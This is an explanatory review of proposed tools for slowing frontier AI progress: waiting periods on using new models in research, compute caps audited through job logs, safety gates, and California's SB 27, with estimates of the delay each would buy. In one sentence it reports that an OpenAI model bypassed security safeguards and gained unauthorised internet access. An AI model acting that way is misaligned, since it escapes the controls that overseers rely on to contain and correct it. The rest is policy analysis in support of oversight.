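Even if officials had all the evidence and had chosen a speed, they would still need a way to make companies keep to it. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI company employees, said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the industry. By December, researchers had worked out several tools in some detail, Anthropic was trying a weak version of one, and a California senator had included two in a bill. Estimates of the time these tools would gain range from a few days to about a year.

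Larsen and Dean observe that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or the labour of people and AI agents, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. A rule that does neither may still be worthwhile. For example, requiring companies to report serious incidents could make AI safer without much delaying the next model.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

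Leicht sorts the proposals into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates make companies meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time. He thinks lasting control of the pace would require all three in sequence.

A research compute cap is an input limit. Amodei's November essay includes a safety gate that, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also proposes a waiting period, which he calls a speed limit, although it restricts which models researchers may use rather than how much progress they may make. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders suggested something closer to a true speed limit.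 Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap.

Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could want strict safety tests without a slowdown, or could want a slowdown but few other rules because slower progress gives defenders time to react. He argues that pacing might even suit people who want AI to flourish, because a moderate pace makes it less likely that progress will overwhelm the government and lead politicians to shut down a company or two or ban new models. This is a political prediction, but the government's abrupt order to Anthropic about foreign nationals suggests he is right to worry about blunt measures.

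### Waiting periods

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build another, without anyone understanding the process. Amodei wants a principled line between the two, and suggests drawing it with the 60 to 90 day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

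A waiting period doesn't stop research, because researchers go on using the previous model. They lose the difference in capability between the newest model and the best one they may use, which depends on how fast models are improving. The table shows how much slower research would be than if researchers could use the newest model immediately, assuming the speed of research is proportional to what AI contributes to it.

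| Time for AI's contribution to double | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 6 months | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| 2 months | 15% | 50% | 64% |
| 1 month | 27% | 75% | 87% |

The same wait therefore has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast, without anyone having to measure the speed of progress or adjust the rule. A 60-day wait also lets a new model help build its successor at most about six times a year, but it doesn't limit how much better each successor can be.

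Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's covers only significantly more capable models.

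Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model as Lifland and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they don't independently confirm each other, because any error in the model would affect both.

In all these estimates, the delay is roughly one waiting period by the time AI research is fully automated, and about two by the end. It grows because slower research makes the next model late, which slows work on the one after it. But it is much smaller than Häggström's 12 to 18 months, which assumed that each of six generations of models would add a full waiting period to the delay. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. If the delay stayed at about twice the wait, gaining a year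 would take a wait of around six months. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

To enforce a waiting period, an auditor must know when a company last changed a model's weights and which models its researchers and AI agents are using. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check this. Amodei considers them the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. They would still have to judge unclear cases, such as whether a new model has helped to improve its successor if a researcher asks it to explain a puzzling result and then designs a better experiment.

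### Caps on computing power for research

Where a waiting period restricts which models researchers use, a research compute cap restricts how much computing power they have. An auditor therefore has to know how the company uses all of its computers, and Larsen and Dean propose a system of disclosures to make this possible:

1. The company logs every job on its computers, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
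2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as something else.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

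The same log could help enforce a waiting period, since it would show which model each job used. Larsen and Dean admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic system. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might actually be using 21%.

They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI research) by about a year. They stress that the estimate is rough and that they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

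A related calculation helps to explain why a cap has such a large effect. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers a company that has to cut the computing power for its experiments, its AI researchers and its main training runs by the same factor, r. Progress eventually becomes slower by a factor of

N = r^((α + β) / (1 + β))

α measures how strongly research depends on computing power, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.8, for example, a tenfold cut in computing power slows progress by a factor of about six.

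Progress at first falls to a tenth of its old speed because the company has a tenth as much computing power for training. Research is affected less than training, so better methods accumulate and make each remaining computer more productive. Progress then recovers to about a sixth of its old speed.

The median in the simulations is also six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, the median would be about five. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The strength of the link between research and computing power, estimated from a poll of AI researchers, also matters. The model treats progress as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start again from scratch. That is harder with less computing power, so a real cut might slow them somewhat more.

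In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. A 15% cap cuts this by a factor of 4.3, which makes progress about three times slower if the median estimate is right. Work that would have taken six months would take about 18, a one-year delay. If the company actually used 21% under the cap, progress would be 2.4 times slower and the delay would be a little over eight months.

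Other researchers disagree about how much progress depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would also grow half as fast. This assumes that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, but such an explosion is what Larsen and Dean most want to slow down.

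Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took a more direct approach by estimating how much computing power developers had used to invent 36 training methods. For the inventions that needed substantial resources, the computing power required doubled every year. Barnett is sceptical about what caps can achieve alone. A cap on computing power would not stop people from finding new methods with small experiments, and nobody knows how much of future progress will come from those methods.

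### Why a six-week delay may add only two or three days

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

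The two claims are compatible. The company may release its next model later and could lose customers as a result, but its researchers keep working in the meantime. They can use the computers for experiments or to improve existing models, and pretraining will start in January with better methods. If better methods and more computers each triple effective computing power every year, a training run that would have taken three months if started in November will take about ten weeks if started in January. That recovers nearly three of the six weeks, before counting any other research.

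These figures may understate how much the delay helps safety. Anthropic says it will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Better security would be valuable even if the delay added no time. OpenAI delayed its most powerful models in September for a more immediate reason. Lotz reports that one of its models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

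Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up with such a delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, as Anthropic is doing, is a real sacrifice. Published records of computing power would help settle the question by showing whether capabilities research had shrunk or only changed form.

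### Caps compared with waiting periods

The table sets the estimates side by side. The delays refer to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Tool | What it restricts | What an auditor must check | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | One training run | That the run hasn't started | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Use of new models in research | Which models do research, and their age | 2 to 4 weeks |
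| 60 to 90 day wait | Use of new models in research | Which models do research, and their age | 2 to 5 months |
| 15% compute cap | Computing power for capabilities research | How the company uses all its computers | About a year |

A cap slows progress immediately, even if AI contributes little to research, because human researchers also need computers for their experiments. A waiting period has most of its effect later, when AI does most of the research and improves quickly. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using both.

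The two tools also weaken in different ways. Suppose a company's total computing power triples every year. After about 16 months, a 15% cap would leave it with more computing power for capabilities research than it had before the cap, because 15% of the new total exceeds 64% of the original one. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to prevent this. A waiting period needs no such adjustment, but it doesn't slow research that people do without the help of new models.

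### How far the law has got

In early December 2026, no American law set a maximum speed for AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators. Amodei wants Congress to require them, along with risk assessments and the other measures he has proposed. He wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

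He also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, so that states could be stricter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and would let Congress override state laws on advanced AI only on the specific points that a federal law already covered.

California may act before Congress does. On 8 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a research compute cap with a waiting period. Both would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the waiting period, a developer could test a new model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research on more capable models.

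The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or make companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Companies that broke the rules could face court orders and daily fines of $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

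Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, but they call this quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they want the legislature to remove or revise its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. As training methods improve, the exemption could let companies do much of their research with smaller models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives other reasons to distrust such thresholds. Some kinds of training improve a model far more than others for the same amount of computation, and a model can do more when it has good tools, such as web search.

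Independent checks of the companies' reports on their use of computing power would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. Companies could choose how to measure their own computing power, and might benefit from research that smaller firms did with their models.

Even a perfect law might come too late to have much effect. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can match the best human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and his colleagues expect it later in 2027. If they are right, a legislature that took a year to strengthen the bill would miss most of the period in which it could help. If such AI arrives several years later than they expect, California has time to test its rules and correct them.

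### Whether a government could hold a chosen speed

All these tools slow progress, so a government could use them to keep it within a range only if companies wanted to go faster than the range allows. The government would also have to know how much to slow progress.

The estimates are too uncertain for the government to get the pace right at the first attempt. If a tenfold cut in computing power slows progress by anything from 3.5 to 8 times, the same relationship implies that a 15% cap slows it by between 2.2 and 3.7 times. Suppose, as in the earlier starting case, that progress would otherwise run at a speed of 5 and the acceptable range is 0.5 to 2. The cap would reduce the speed to between 1.4 and 2.3, so the government couldn't be sure of meeting the upper limit.

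A government could cap the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research, measure how fast capabilities rise, and adjust the cap accordingly. The AI Futures Project proposed this in August. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. If the government wanted models to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and they were gaining 20, it would need to cut computing power for capabilities research by about 31%, according to the median estimate. A 15% cap, for example, would fall to about 10%.

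Adjusting the pace in response to measured progress fails if the measurements take too long. If evaluators need three months to measure the speed of progress, and it doubles in that time, the government will be correcting for half the actual speed. Leicht makes a similar point about oversight by regular reports, since a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Passing a new law for each adjustment would be slower still. SB 27 would give an agency some power to adjust the pace, and Amodei's proposal would give one some power to adjust the length of the waiting period. A waiting period can also compensate for slow measurement, because its effect grows automatically as models improve faster.

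*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a complete pause may come too early and use up the opportunity, because nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most useful. It recommends adjustable brakes instead, either caps that rise at a rate the government can change or taxes the government can raise and lower. Raising a cap gradually also reduces the risk of a rebound.

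Relaxing caps and waiting periods can speed up progress only as far as companies are willing and able to go. If progress fell below the lower limit because chips were scarce or investors had lost interest, removing them all would make little difference. The government would need other measures, such as paying for computers or funding research.
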